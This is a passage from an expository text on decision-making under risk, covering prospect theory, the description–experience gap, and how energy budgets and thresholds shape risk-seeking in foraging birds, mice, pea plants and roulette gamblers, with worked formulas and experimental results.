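In their meta-analysis, Imai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between curvature for gains and curvature for losses across the 227 cases where researchers had estimated both. Groups that were more risk-averse for gains were usually more risk-seeking for losses. Part of the correlation may come from the method, since a question format that reduces curvature for gains may also reduce it for losses. Each estimate summarises a whole group, so the correlation cannot show which individuals were risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses.

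Few people follow prospect theory in every problem. Millroth and colleagues tested nine choice patterns that fit prospect theory but not expected utility theory, and counted how many each person showed. Nobody showed all nine, and the most common number was two. Ruggeri and colleagues made a similar count in their own data, where the most common number was five. These counts cover effects other than reflection, but they suggest that the typical participant matches the theory only some of the time.

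### Learning the odds from experience

Everyone in these studies read the amounts and the probabilities. In a decision from experience, people have to learn them, often by pressing on-screen buttons that pay out different sums. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes three common set-ups. In the first, people sample the buttons freely before making one choice that counts. In the second, every press counts. The third is like the second, except that people also learn what the other button would have paid.

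People can choose differently when they learn about a gamble from experience instead of a description, especially if one outcome is rare. Most people who read about a 10 per cent chance of £10 prefer it to a sure £1, but *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* notes that most choose the sure £1 if they have learned about the options from experience. Researchers call this difference the description–experience gap. People seem to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they encounter them.

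Small samples are one cause, as with the birds that happen to find a feeder empty on both visits. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the £10. *Experience and rationality under risk* mentions recency as another cause, meaning that people are influenced more by the latest results, which are unlikely to include a rare outcome, than by earlier ones.

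The gap also affects gambles with a high chance of paying out. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people $3 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $4, and the same choice with losses instead of gains. People who had sampled the options gambled more for gains, and less for losses, than people who had read a description. They gave too little weight to the rare outcome, a 20 per cent chance of $0, which made the gamble more attractive when they might win $4 and less attractive when they might lose it. The odds and amounts are nearly the same as in the top row of the 1979 table, with the amounts divided by a thousand.

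Ludvig and Spetch (2011) used gambles without rare outcomes in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*. Students chose between coloured doors on a screen. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 0 or 40 with equal chances. Two more doors took away points in the same amounts. At other times in the session, they read descriptions of these gambles and chose without seeing the results.

The 56 students included in the analysis were risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses with the described gambles, but risk-seeking for gains and risk-averse for losses with the doors. In a second experiment, 27 students learned about the doors first and then made both kinds of choice without seeing any results. The doors again produced the reversed pattern, but the usual reflection effect for described gambles was not statistically significant.

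Unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation for the reversal. The students had to try every door several times, the risky doors paid out very close to half the time, and many students correctly reported even odds afterwards. If unfamiliarity were the cause, the reversal should also have faded with practice. Instead it tended to grow, though the increase was not statistically reliable. *Outcome uncertainty influences probability perception and risk attitudes* points out that the experiments covered only even odds, so they don't show what happens at other probabilities.

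### The weight of extreme outcomes

Ludvig and Spetch suggested that people give too much weight to the best and worst outcomes they have experienced in a particular setting, perhaps because they remember those most easily. Among the four doors, the best outcome (a gain of 40) and the worst (a loss of 40) were both behind risky doors.

Extra weight on extreme outcomes could reverse the usual pattern. Suppose an extreme outcome counts one and a half times as much as any other. An even chance of winning 40 points or nothing then seems worth (0 + 1.5 × 40)/2.5 = 24 points, which is better than a sure 20. An even chance of losing 40 points or nothing seems like a loss of 24, which is worse than a sure loss of 20. The value function is straight in this example, so the extra weight alone makes the person seek risk for gains and avoid it for losses.

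If this explanation is right, the door with 0 or 40 points should become unattractive when 0 is the worst outcome and 40 is no longer the best. *Reward context determines risky choice in pigeons and humans* (Ludvig, Madan and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that created this setting by leaving out losses. In it, 27 students chose between a sure 20 points and a gamble on 0 or 40, and at other times between a sure 60 and a gamble on 40 or 80. With the same weight of one and a half for extremes, the low gamble seems worth 16 points and the high gamble 64, so people should avoid the low gamble and take the high one.

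Six pigeons faced similar choices with cups of food. At the low level, they chose between one cup and an even chance of none or two. At the high level, they chose between three cups and an even chance of two or four. By the end of training, both the pigeons and the students chose the risky option about 35 percentage points more often at the high level than at the low one. Both species avoided risk at the low level and tended to seek it at the high level.

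Students favoured the door with 0 or 40 points in the 2011 experiments and avoided it in 2014, although its rewards and odds had not changed. A value function with a fixed reference point at zero cannot explain this. If the reference point is moved to 40, the average of all the rewards in the 2014 experiment, the low rewards count as losses and the high ones as gains. Prospect theory then predicts risk-seeking for the low rewards and risk aversion for the high ones, but the students and the pigeons avoided risk with the low rewards and leaned towards it with the high ones.

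Hunger does not explain the pigeons' behaviour, because the birds faced both levels of reward in the same sessions, when their energy reserves were equivalent. A special dislike of getting nothing could explain why they were cautious when rewards were low, but not why they were bolder when rewards were high. Ludvig and colleagues add that people showed the same pattern in earlier work when every reward was above zero.

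The evidence for a role of memory is less direct. In another study, Madan, Ludvig and Spetch found that people's risk preferences were correlated with how much better they remembered the extreme outcomes, but the correlation does not show which causes the other. If people remember a win of 40 as more frequent than it was, they expect the risky door to pay more on average, so choosing it is not strictly risk-seeking. But many of the students in 2011 knew that the odds were even, so they may have given the extreme outcomes more importance without misjudging their frequency.

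### Preference, noisy perception or difficulty

Imprecise perception could also make people look risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses, even if their value function were straight. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford (2021) proposed a model for small-stakes gambles in which people form only a rough impression of an amount, with an error that grows in proportion to the amount. Someone who knows that their impressions are unreliable does well to adjust each one towards the amounts typical of the setting. Unusually large amounts then seem smaller than they are, and unusually small ones seem larger.

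After this adjustment, an amount x seems, on average, proportional to x^b, where

b = s² / (s² + e²).

Here s² is the variance of the amounts in the setting and e² is the variance of the error in perceiving them, both on a logarithmic scale. If perception is perfect, e² is 0 and b is 1, so twice the amount seems twice as large. b falls as perception gets noisier.

If b is 0.67, $100 seems only 2^0.67, or 1.59, times as large as $50. An even chance of $100 therefore seems worth about 0.8 times as much as a sure $50, so the person takes the $50. A loss of $100 also seems only 1.59 times as bad as a loss of $50, so the person prefers an even chance of losing $100 to a sure loss of $50. A value function with an exponent of 0.67 would, on average, produce the same choices.

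A single choice cannot show whether the curvature comes from noise or from taste. If it comes from noise, it should weaken when people perceive the amounts more precisely, and it should be strongest in people whose answers vary most from one occasion to the next. If it comes from taste, neither has to be true. Curvature also depends on the form of the question, which a stable preference does not explain. Imai and colleagues regard errors in perceiving and processing the options as a promising explanation for this dependence.

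Ryan Oprea's 2024 experiment tested the related idea that people find gambles hard to evaluate. Participants saw sets of boxes containing sums of money. In the risky version, they received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the riskless version, they received the average of all the boxes for certain, so they could calculate exactly what it paid. Participants misjudged the riskless version in much the same way as the gambles, and attitudes to risk cannot explain their errors when no risk was involved.

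Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues replied that many participants had misunderstood the task. Three quarters had answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. Those who answered every question correctly valued the riskless boxes much closer to their true average than the gambles. If that reading is correct, much of the similarity arose because confused participants treated the riskless boxes as gambles, and the remaining difference may reflect a real attitude to risk.

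Other findings support the idea that difficulty affects at least the probability weights. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber found that people who were less sure of their own valuations responded less to differences in probability. Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider fully described each gamble to people and then let them see samples from it. According to Imai and colleagues, the weak response to probabilities disappeared, even though the samples added no new information.

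If difficulty produced the whole pattern, we might expect the pattern to be strongest in people who struggle with numbers. Nearly three quarters of the participants in Millroth and colleagues' study had low numeracy, yet fewer of their choices fitted prospect theory than in the 19-country study, where most participants had a university education. This is not decisive, because confused people may also answer at random, which weakens any pattern.

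With the coloured doors, the students sought risk for gains and avoided it for losses, which is harder to explain in either of these ways. If 40 points had seemed less than twice as large as 20, they would have done the opposite, as they did with the described gambles. If experience had only made the gambles easier to understand, they should have become closer to indifferent between options with equal means.

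## How the need to reach a threshold reverses the attitude to risk

Prospect theory explains the switch from risk-seeking to risk aversion by how people value gains and losses. A threshold can produce the same switch in a chooser that cares only about reaching it. In Stephens's 1981 model of a small bird in winter, the switch follows from the bird's chance of having enough energy reserves at dusk.

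A day's food is the sum of many small finds, so the bird's possible reserves at dusk roughly follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Let m be the mean of that curve, s its standard deviation and R the reserves the bird needs. Its chance of surviving the night is

P = 1 − Φ((R − m)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. To see how spread affects survival, keep m fixed and differentiate with respect to s:

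dP/ds = φ((R − m)/s) × (R − m)/s².

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. Both φ and s² are always positive, so the derivative has the same sign as R − m. This gives the energy budget rule, under which more spread improves the bird's chances if its expected reserves are below the requirement and reduces them if its expected reserves are above it.

Suppose the bird needs 10 units and chooses between two foods with the same mean, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 4. If it expects to end the day with 12 units, it survives 97.7 per cent of the time on the steady food and 69.1 per cent on the variable one. If it expects only 8, its chances are 2.3 per cent on the steady food and 30.9 per cent on the variable one, because reaching 10 requires a result two standard deviations above the mean on the steady food but only half a standard deviation above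 it on the variable one.

Under prospect theory, loss aversion makes the switch from risk-seeking to risk aversion happen below the reference point. In Stephens's model, the switch happens exactly at the requirement, where both foods give an even chance of survival.

The formula also covers foods with different means. McNamara and Houston (1992) show in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging* that the best food is the one with the highest value of (m − R)/s. A bird can therefore improve its chance of survival by choosing a food with a lower mean. If it expects 12 units from the variable food, switching to a steady food that brings it to an average of 11 raises its chance from 69.1 to 84.1 per cent. If it expects 8 units from the steady food, switching to a variable food that brings it to an average of 7 raises its chance from 2.3 to 22.7 per cent.

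### When variance hardly matters

The sign of R − m shows which food is better, but not how much better. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, measured this by subtracting the chance of survival on a constant food from the chance on a variable food with the same mean. The constant food guarantees survival if the mean is above the requirement and death if it is below. The table gives the chances of survival for a bird that needs 10 units.

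| Expected reserves | Constant food | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | under 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0% | under 0.1% | 15.9% |
| 8 | 0% | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 9.5 | 0% | 30.9% | 45.0% |
| 10.5 | 100% | 69.1% | 55.0% |
| 12 | 100% | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 14 | 100% | over 99.9% | 84.1% |
| 18 | 100% | over 99.9% | 97.7% |

A bird that expects 10.5 units lowers its chance of survival by 45 percentage points if it chooses the most variable food over the constant one. The reduction is 16 points at 14 units and 2 points at 18. Below the requirement, the advantage of choosing the variable food shrinks in the same way as the expected amount falls. A bird that expects 18 units will almost certainly live and one that expects 2 will almost certainly die, whichever food it chooses.

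Lim and colleagues call this the gradual budget rule. They conclude that natural selection strongly favours the predicted choice only when expected reserves are near the threshold. Further away, an animal might be risk-averse, risk-seeking or indifferent, because none of these attitudes reduces its fitness much.

An earlier model by McNamara and Houston makes a narrower prediction. It assumes that animals sometimes misjudge their options, but less often when the difference between them is large. The probability of choosing the worse of two options is 1/(1 + e^(βc)), where c is the loss from choosing it and β measures how sensitive the animal is to such losses. If β is 10, a bird that expects 12 units will choose the variable food over the steady food about 5 per cent of the time, while a bird that expects 18 will do so about 44 per cent of the time, which is close to indifference. Lim and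 colleagues object that weak selection does not favour indifference over the other attitudes. If they are right, well-fed animals could firmly prefer either the variable or the steady food.

When both foods vary, the difference between them also disappears at the threshold. With standard deviations of 1 and 4, the steadier food's advantage is 14 percentage points at 10.5 units, rises to about 29 near 11.7 and falls to 2 at 18. So the claim that selection is strongest right beside the threshold holds only when one food is constant.

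The gradual rule can explain some results that seemed to contradict the energy budget rule, such as gambling by well-fed animals. But it makes the theory harder to test, because an experimenter must know how far an animal's expected reserves are from its requirement, as well as whether they are above or below it.

### Choosing again during the day

In 1982, Houston and McNamara pointed out a hidden assumption in Stephens's calculation, which is that the bird chooses one food at the start of the day and cannot change to the other. A bird that can switch at any time does best by comparing its requirement with the reserves it can now expect at dusk. If it has x units, gains g units an hour on average after its own energy use, and has t hours left, it should change foods when it crosses the line

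x + gt = R.

A bird should take the steadier food if it expects to get more than it needs, and the more variable food if it expects to fall short. Suppose it needs 10 units and gains one an hour on average. With 8 units and four hours left, it expects to reach 12, so it should choose the steadier food. If it still has 8 units three hours later, it expects to reach only 9, so it should switch to the more variable food.

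A bird that starts exactly on the line has an even chance of survival if it has to keep to one food. If it can switch, its chance is s₂/(s₁ + s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the steady and the variable food, which gives 80 per cent for values of 1 and 4. When the bird is below the line, the large swings of the variable food can carry it back above, and once it is there, the small swings of the steady food make it less likely to fall far below again.

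The same reasoning applies to choosing between kinds of prey. In a 1985 model by Houston and McNamara, a bird meets two kinds and would gain energy fastest by eating only the more profitable one. When its reserves are above the switching line, it should still eat both, because this makes its intake steadier. When they are below the line, it should ignore the poorer prey, which raises both the mean and the variance of its intake.

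The model also predicts that an animal will keep gambling after bad luck with the variable food, because it is then further below the line. Good luck may carry it above the line, and it should then switch to the steady food. Houston and Rosenström note that people often do the opposite, abandoning a variable option after a bad result, and that monkeys have done so too.

The chance to go on feeding also changes the shape of the value function. At dusk the function is a step, since 9.9 units are worth nothing and 10.1 are worth survival. Earlier in the day, that small difference matters much less, because the bird still has time to gain or lose several units. If it eats the same food for the rest of the day, reserves of x are worth

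V(x) = Φ((x + gt − R)/(k√t)),

where k is the standard deviation of one hour's gain. The square root appears because the variances of independent hours add up, so the standard deviation over four hours is only twice that of one hour.

With four hours left and g and k both equal to 1, reserves of 4, 6 and 8 units give survival chances of 15.9, 50 and 84.1 per cent. The curve of survival chance against reserves is S-shaped, convex below 6 units and concave above. Suppose the bird can take a single gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing 2 units before it goes back to feeding. Gambling would cut its chance of survival from 84.1 to 73.9 per cent if it has 8 units, but raise it from 15.9 to 26.1 per cent if it has 4.

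As dusk approaches, the curve becomes steeper and its midpoint moves towards the requirement. With one hour left, the midpoint is at 9 units, so a bird with 8 units is below it. Three hours earlier, the gamble would have lowered the bird's chance of survival, but now it raises that chance from 15.9 to 42.1 per cent.

This curve bends in the same directions as prospect theory's value function, though whether it justifies that theory is disputed. The curve does not imply loss aversion, because it is equally steep just above and just below its midpoint.

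Lim and colleagues argued that the Arrow–Pratt index, which economists use to measure risk aversion, cannot describe the threshold model because a step has no usable slope. Houston and Rosenström replied that the animal decides before dusk, when the function is smooth. The index is −V″/V′, the rate at which the slope is falling divided by the slope. For the curve above, it equals (x + gt − R)/(k²t), so it is zero at the midpoint and moves further from zero on both sides. An animal well above the switching line should therefore give up more food to avoid a small gamble than an animal just above it, even though the gamble hardly affects its survival. The amount of food an animal would give up for certainty can thus increase while selection on its choice weakens.

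### Bold and timid bets at roulette

Gamblers with a target face a similar problem. Suppose someone has $10, needs $20 and bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where red wins with probability 18/38 and pays even money. If they bet everything at once, they succeed 47.4 per cent of the time. If they bet $1 at a time until they reach $20 or run out of money, they succeed only about 25.9 per cent of the time.

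With a fixed stake, the chance of reaching a target N stakes above zero from a starting point of x stakes is

(1 − (q/p)^x)/(1 − (q/p)^N),

where p is the chance of winning a bet and q the chance of losing it. For $1 bets, x is 10 and N is 20. For $5 bets they are 2 and 4, and the chance of success is 44.8 per cent.

Large bets work better because the gambler makes fewer of them. Every dollar staked loses about 5.3 cents on average, so a single $10 bet loses an average of 53 cents. Someone who bets $1 at a time makes an average of about 92 bets before reaching the target or running out of money, and loses an average of $4.83.

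In 1965, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that bold play is the best strategy when the chance of winning each bet is at most one half. A bold player stakes everything they have, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* cites Ross's proof that the smallest possible bets are best when the chance is at least one half. If the roulette player won each bet with probability 20/38 instead, a single $10 bet would reach the target 52.6 per cent of the time, and repeated $1 bets would reach it 74.1 per cent of the time.

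The gambler's situation is like the bird's, but without a deadline. At unfavourable odds, a gambler who keeps playing can expect to fall further short of the target, so bold play is best even with $19 in hand. At favourable odds, repeated small bets would on average take the gambler past the target. The main danger is then running out of money first, which small bets make less likely.

*Continuous-Time Red and Black* extends the result to a player whose position changes continuously. To have the best chance of reaching the goal, the player should maximise the mean change divided by its variance. A larger variance raises this ratio when the mean is negative, by bringing it closer to zero, but lowers it when the mean is positive.

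A bold gambler isn't necessarily risk-seeking in the strict sense, because the $10 bet has a lower mean than a single $1 bet. The gambler chooses it to avoid a long series of losing bets.

Whether bold play is the best strategy also depends on the casino's rules. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, showed that it remains best if the largest permitted bet divides the target exactly, as a $5 limit does for a $20 target. With a $6 limit, it may not be. According to Chen et al., in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, bold play is still best for even-money bets at unfavourable odds when inflation keeps raising the target.

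### Surviving more than one night

Some researchers have generalized the energy budget rule. Sandeep Mishra, for example, proposed in 2014 that decision-makers should seek risk whenever they are far from a goal. Houston and Rosenström reject this because low reserves alone do not make gambling worthwhile. A bird may have almost no reserves at dawn and still expect to have plenty by dusk. It may also be so close to starving that a gamble could kill it within the hour, a danger Stephens left out.

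McNamara and Houston describe a model in which an animal dies as soon as its reserves reach zero, but has no deadline at dusk. In each period its reserves rise by one unit with probability p, fall by one with probability q or stay the same. If p is greater than q, an animal that starts with x units has a (q/p)^x chance of ever starving. Suppose a steady food has a p of 0.2 and a q of 0.1, and a variable food has a p of 0.5 and a q of 0.4. Both give an average gain of 0.1 units per period. An animal with 3 units has a 12.5 per cent chance of eventually starving on the steady food and a 51.2 per cent chance on the variable one. The steady food is better at every level of reserves, including the lowest.

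When an animal can starve both during the day and at night, the best choice depends on the time of day as well as on its reserves. Early in the day, it should avoid risk whatever its reserves. Near dusk, an animal with very low reserves should still avoid risk, so that it does not die before nightfall. One with somewhat more, but too little to survive the night, should take risks, and one with plenty should avoid them.

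Bad weather can produce a similar pattern even without nightfall. Barnard and colleagues modelled an animal whose feeding was interrupted at unpredictable times. In one of their examples, the animal should avoid risk when it is about to starve, take risks at intermediate reserves, where the main danger is an interruption that outlasts its supplies, and avoid risk again at high reserves.

The rule changes further when the animal has to survive a whole winter. In the one-night model, all reserves above the requirement are equally good. Over many days, extra reserves have value because a bird that only just survives one night starts the next day with almost no reserves, although each extra unit adds less than the one before. If there is no day and night and the animal can gain energy on average, its value function is concave throughout, so it should always avoid risk. If it loses energy on average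 whichever food it chooses, it should be risk-averse at high reserves but may do better by gambling at low ones. With a nightly fast, there is again a range of reserves near dusk at which gambling is best.

Natural selection may act only weakly on gambling in that range, however. McNamara and Houston measure selection pressure by multiplying how much a wrong choice harms an animal by the probability that the animal will face that choice. A bird short of food near dusk loses a lot by playing safe, but few birds are in that position at any one time, since those that are will probably die overnight. In their model, birds that always chose the steady food had only a slightly higher death rate than birds that switched at the best times, while birds that always chose the variable food had a much higher one. We might therefore expect animals to follow the cautious half of the energy budget rule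 more reliably than the gambling half.

Predators and disease do not change which food is best if only survival matters and the danger is the same for every food, because they reduce the chance of survival by the same proportion whichever food the animal eats. If one food is more dangerous to collect than another, the animal has to weigh energy against safety.

Even when the danger is equal, it can change the best choice if energy also produces offspring. In a model by McNamara, Merad and Houston, an animal stores food up to a limit and turns any surplus into offspring. If it gains energy on average and can die only of starvation, it should always avoid risk. If it may also die of other causes, it should avoid risk at low reserves and seek it at high ones, which is the reverse of the energy budget rule. An animal close to the limit may not live long enough to reach it slowly, so gambling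 on immediate offspring becomes more attractive.

### A second threshold for reproduction

Andrew Hurly's two-threshold model has a requirement R for surviving the night and a higher requirement Q for reproducing. In the version used by Lim and colleagues, an option's score is

w × P(reserves exceed R) + (1 − w) × P(reserves exceed Q),

where w is the importance of survival relative to reproduction. The next table shows the scores when R is 10, Q is 20 and both count equally.

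| Expected reserves | Constant food | Standard deviation of 4 | Standard deviation of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

At 12 units the animal should choose the constant food, because a gamble could easily kill it and would seldom allow it to reproduce. At 18, the food with moderate variance is best. It gives the animal a 31 per cent chance of reproducing and only a 2 per cent chance of starving, whereas the highest variance raises these chances to 43 and 25 per cent. At 15, midway between the thresholds, all three foods have the same score. If survival counted for more than reproduction, gambling would become the better choice only closer to the upper threshold.

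Between the two thresholds, an animal should become more willing to take risks as its prospects improve. Under the energy budget rule, however, it would avoid risk throughout that range.

Hurly developed the model to explain a puzzling result with wild rufous hummingbirds. In *Context-dependent, risk-sensitive foraging preferences in wild rufous hummingbirds* (1999), Hurly and Oseen offered the birds three kinds of artificial flower, each containing an average of 30 microlitres of sugar solution. The birds preferred the flowers with low variance to the constant ones, and the constant ones to those with high variance. But when offered only two kinds at a time, they preferred the constant flowers to either variable kind.

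A model with two thresholds can explain the preference for a little variance, but not why that preference disappeared when there were only two kinds of flower. In the model, the score of each kind does not depend on the others, so removing one kind should not reverse the order of the remaining two.

Klassen (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging in Rufous Hummingbirds (Selasphorus rufus)*, tested the model on 20 wild males in Alberta during the mating season. The birds fed from a plate with 18 wells, and coloured rings marked the constant, moderately variable and highly variable wells. The wells averaged 20 microlitres of nectar for half of the birds and 30 for the other half. Klassen assumed that both amounts kept the birds between the two thresholds, and that the smaller amount left them closer to starvation. As the model predicts, the birds with less nectar preferred the constant wells and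 those with more preferred the moderately variable ones.

After each bird had made 60 feeding visits, Klassen changed the colours and made one of the variable options either more or less variable. Both groups now favoured the constant wells, even though the birds with more nectar had previously preferred moderate variance. The model does not predict this. Klassen suggests that the birds were playing safe in a new environment. If so, they were responding to unfamiliarity as well as to outcome risk.

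Klassen did not measure the birds' energy reserves or either threshold. The birds drank only about a quarter to a third of the nectar on offer, so the plate did not leave them short of food. Klassen argues that digestion and the time needed for courtship and defending territory may have limited their intake, and that the birds may have been following habits that evolved where food was scarcer. Individual birds differed widely, and several of those with less nectar clearly preferred the most variable wells.

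Another experiment with the same species had the opposite result. Bacon, Hurly and Healy (2010), in *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions*, gave hummingbirds weak or strong sugar solution for several days and then tested them on weak or strong solution. Birds that had weak solution before and during the test chose the variable option more often, and birds on strong solution chose the constant one more often, as the energy budget rule predicts.

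The two-threshold model could explain both experiments if the birds on weak solution expected to fall below the survival threshold while Klassen's birds were between the thresholds. Without measurements of the birds' reserves, this is only a guess. The model allows risk-seeking both below the survival threshold and just below the reproductive one, so a single change of preference is weak evidence for it. Houston and Rosenström would count it as strong evidence if animals preferred intermediate variance or switched preference twice as conditions improved.

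## What animals choose when food is short or plentiful

In 1980, Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam ran the first direct test of whether birds gamble when they are short of food. They tested seven yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American songbirds, by letting them choose between a constant and a variable feeder. Five birds chose while getting enough seed to meet a full day's energy needs, and they preferred the constant feeder. Four chose while getting too little, and they preferred the variable one. Two of the birds were tested under both conditions, and they changed their preference.

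Caraco's 1981 experiments with dark-eyed juncos, which used the same kind of aviary and procedure, show how an experimenter can put a bird above or below its requirement. At 10°C, with ten hours of light, a 19-gram junco ate about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight constant. It ate 163 in the first 90 minutes, so it needed another 602. Caraco then withheld food for one, two or four hours before supplying it at a fixed average rate. The last three columns of the table give the number of experiments in which a bird preferred each feeder or neither.

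| Ration | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Expected seeds (602 needed) | Constant | Neither | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Short | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

In a typical experiment, one feeder always gave three seeds and the other gave either none or six with equal probability. The bird first visited each feeder 12 times, with only one feeder offering food on each trial. It then chose freely between them 25 times, and Caraco counted 18 or more visits to the same feeder as a preference. Both feeders gave the same total number of seeds during training, so an unlucky start cannot explain why a bird avoided the variable feeder.

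The 84 experiments came from only four birds. Just two of them experienced all three rations, both in the same order. Still, the change in those two birds was large. On the short ration, one chose the constant feeder on 8 per cent of trials and the other on 23 per cent. Caraco suspected that birds kept visiting the feeder they liked less to check whether it had changed, which would be a response to unfamiliarity rather than to outcome risk.

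The short ration raises a problem for the usual explanation. The variable feeder never gave more than twice the average amount, so even a bird that won every gamble for the rest of the day would have eaten only 540 seeds, fewer than the 602 a junco needed to keep its weight. A bird that falls short loses weight but doesn't necessarily die, so gambling may still have helped if survival took fewer seeds. The birds may also have been following a habit that helps in the wild, where a lucky find can be far larger than twice the average.

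With the balanced ration, the birds would have ended up only 17 seeds short on average, so the choice of feeder should have mattered much more. A bird that always gambled on none or six would have had about a one in three chance of reaching 602 seeds, while one that always used the constant feeder would have fallen just short. Yet the birds usually had no preference or chose the constant feeder. But Caraco's estimate of the daily requirement had a standard error of about 40 seeds, so the birds' expected intake could have been above or below the true requirement.

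In a 1990 experiment, Caraco and colleagues used temperature to change how much energy yellow-eyed juncos needed, while keeping the food the same. The birds again chose between a feeder that always gave three seeds and one that gave either none or six with equal probability. At 19°C, three seeds per trial were enough to maintain their weight, and they preferred the constant feeder. At 1°C, three seeds were too few, and they preferred the variable one. In *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, Bateson (2002) calls this experiment the clearest demonstration of the effect. Barnard and Brown had reported a similar switch in common shrews in 1985.

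### Pea plants

In 2016, Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh looked for the same switch in pea plants. They divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same mean nutrient concentration, which stayed constant in one pot and varied over time in the other. A plant that grew more of its roots in the variable pot counted as risk-seeking. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the mean concentration was low, and more in the constant pot when it was high.

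To test whether this was the best response, Dener and colleagues grew other plants at various constant concentrations and estimated how well they did at each. The resulting curve was S-shaped. By Jensen's inequality, variation should help a plant on the lower, convex part of this curve and harm it on the upper, concave part, which matches how the roots grew.

Houston and Rosenström accept that the plants responded to variability but reject this explanation. The energy budget rule assumes that only the total amount of food matters, so a bird that finds ten seeds in the morning and two in the afternoon ends the day in the same state as one that finds two and then ten. A plant that receives rich nutrients early can grow more roots and leaves, which change what it can do with later nutrients. Two plants that receive the same total may end up in different states, so a curve that Dener and colleagues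 measured under constant conditions cannot show how well a plant will do when conditions vary.

One commentary on the experiment suggested that peas are more rational than animals, but Dener and colleagues said the plants' behaviour might not have evolved as a response to risk.

### Ten studies out of 35

Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species in 1996. Bateson later wrote that these studies strongly suggested an effect of energy budgets, with animals tending to avoid risk when they had enough food and seek it when they did not. In the next major review, Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013) found the predicted switch in only ten of 35 experiments in which researchers had changed the animals' energy budgets. Failures to find the switch had become more common over the years, even though journals probably favour positive results.

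Ten successes in 35 studies are still more than we would expect from chance. If energy budgets never affected choice, a conventional statistical test would find a switch in the predicted direction in about one of the 35. Selective publication could account for some of the other successes. But the failures include any experiments that were too small to detect an effect, so the count does not show that the effect is absent in the other 25.

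In 2000, Sharoni Shafir drew a more favourable conclusion from the studies in the 1996 review and some newer ones. Lim and colleagues explain that Shafir measured how strong each preference was instead of sorting the studies into successes and failures. The energy budget predicted which option animals preferred, and the variable option's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) predicted how strongly they preferred it. An even chance of zero or six seeds has a coefficient of 1. An even chance of two or four seeds has a coefficient of 0.33, so animals should find it harder to tell apart from a guaranteed three.

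Caraco's results fit Shafir's account in one respect. On the ample ration, juncos preferred the variable feeder in only two experiments, and both offered three or seven seeds against a sure five. This gamble had the smallest relative spread in the series (a coefficient of variation of 0.4), so the preference for the constant feeder should have been weakest there. But Shafir's account does not explain why the birds preferred the variable feeder.

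The two reviews can both be right, because an average tendency can exist across many experiments even if most of them are too small or too badly designed to show it. Kacelnik and El Mouden also argued that nobody should have expected even the early experiments to support the rule, because the underlying models assume that an animal already knows every probability. They wanted to replace these models with ones based on how animals learn and perceive amounts.

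### Body size and distance from the threshold

Kacelnik and Bateson noticed in 1996 that the rule's failures tended to involve larger species. This makes sense if the rule depends on the danger of starving overnight. A rufous hummingbird weighs 3.5 grams, feeds every 10 to 15 minutes and has to lower its metabolic rate at night to save energy. A larger animal can live off its reserves for longer, so one poor day of foraging is much less dangerous.

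Body size may explain many of the failures with rats and pigeons, but it does not explain every failure. Two experiments that changed how much food starlings received found no effect on their attitude to risk, though starlings are about four times as heavy as juncos. Laboratory mice are not much heavier than juncos. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011) gave mice one lever that always delivered a small reward and another that sometimes delivered a larger one, with the same average payoff. Well-fed mice were indifferent, but mice that had gone without food or water avoided the risky lever when the reward was sugar solution. Leblond and colleagues concluded that their results falsify the rule.

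Distance from the threshold can explain more of the failures. Under the gradual budget rule of Lim and colleagues, the indifferent mice and the cautious hungry ones would not count against the theory if their reserves were far from the requirement. But the juncos do not fit this explanation well, because they switched most clearly on the rations furthest from their estimated requirement.

Some of the 25 failures may also have occurred because the experimenters' predictions were wrong. Houston and Rosenström point out that the count records whether animals made the switch researchers expected, but natural selection may have prepared the animals for a more complicated environment. For example, a hungry animal that could starve before nightfall should not always gamble. But if researchers can work out the right prediction only after seeing the result, the failures give the theory no support.

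### Scalar utility theory

Kacelnik and colleagues proposed a rival explanation, scalar utility theory, which needs no threshold. It builds on Weber's law, under which the smallest difference an animal can notice between two amounts is proportional to their size. A bird should find it about as hard to tell 20 seeds from 24 as to tell 10 from 12. The theory extends this idea to memory by proposing that an animal remembers an amount μ with a random error whose standard deviation is γμ, where γ is a constant. The animal thus remembers large amounts less precisely than small ones.

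Suppose a starling chooses between a sure five pellets and an even chance of three or seven. In one version of the theory, it recalls one past reward from each option and takes the option with the larger remembered amount. Kacelnik and Brito e Abreu estimated that γ is 0.4 for starlings. The chance that a remembered 5 seems larger than a remembered 3 is then

Φ((5 − 3)/(0.4 × √(5² + 3²))),

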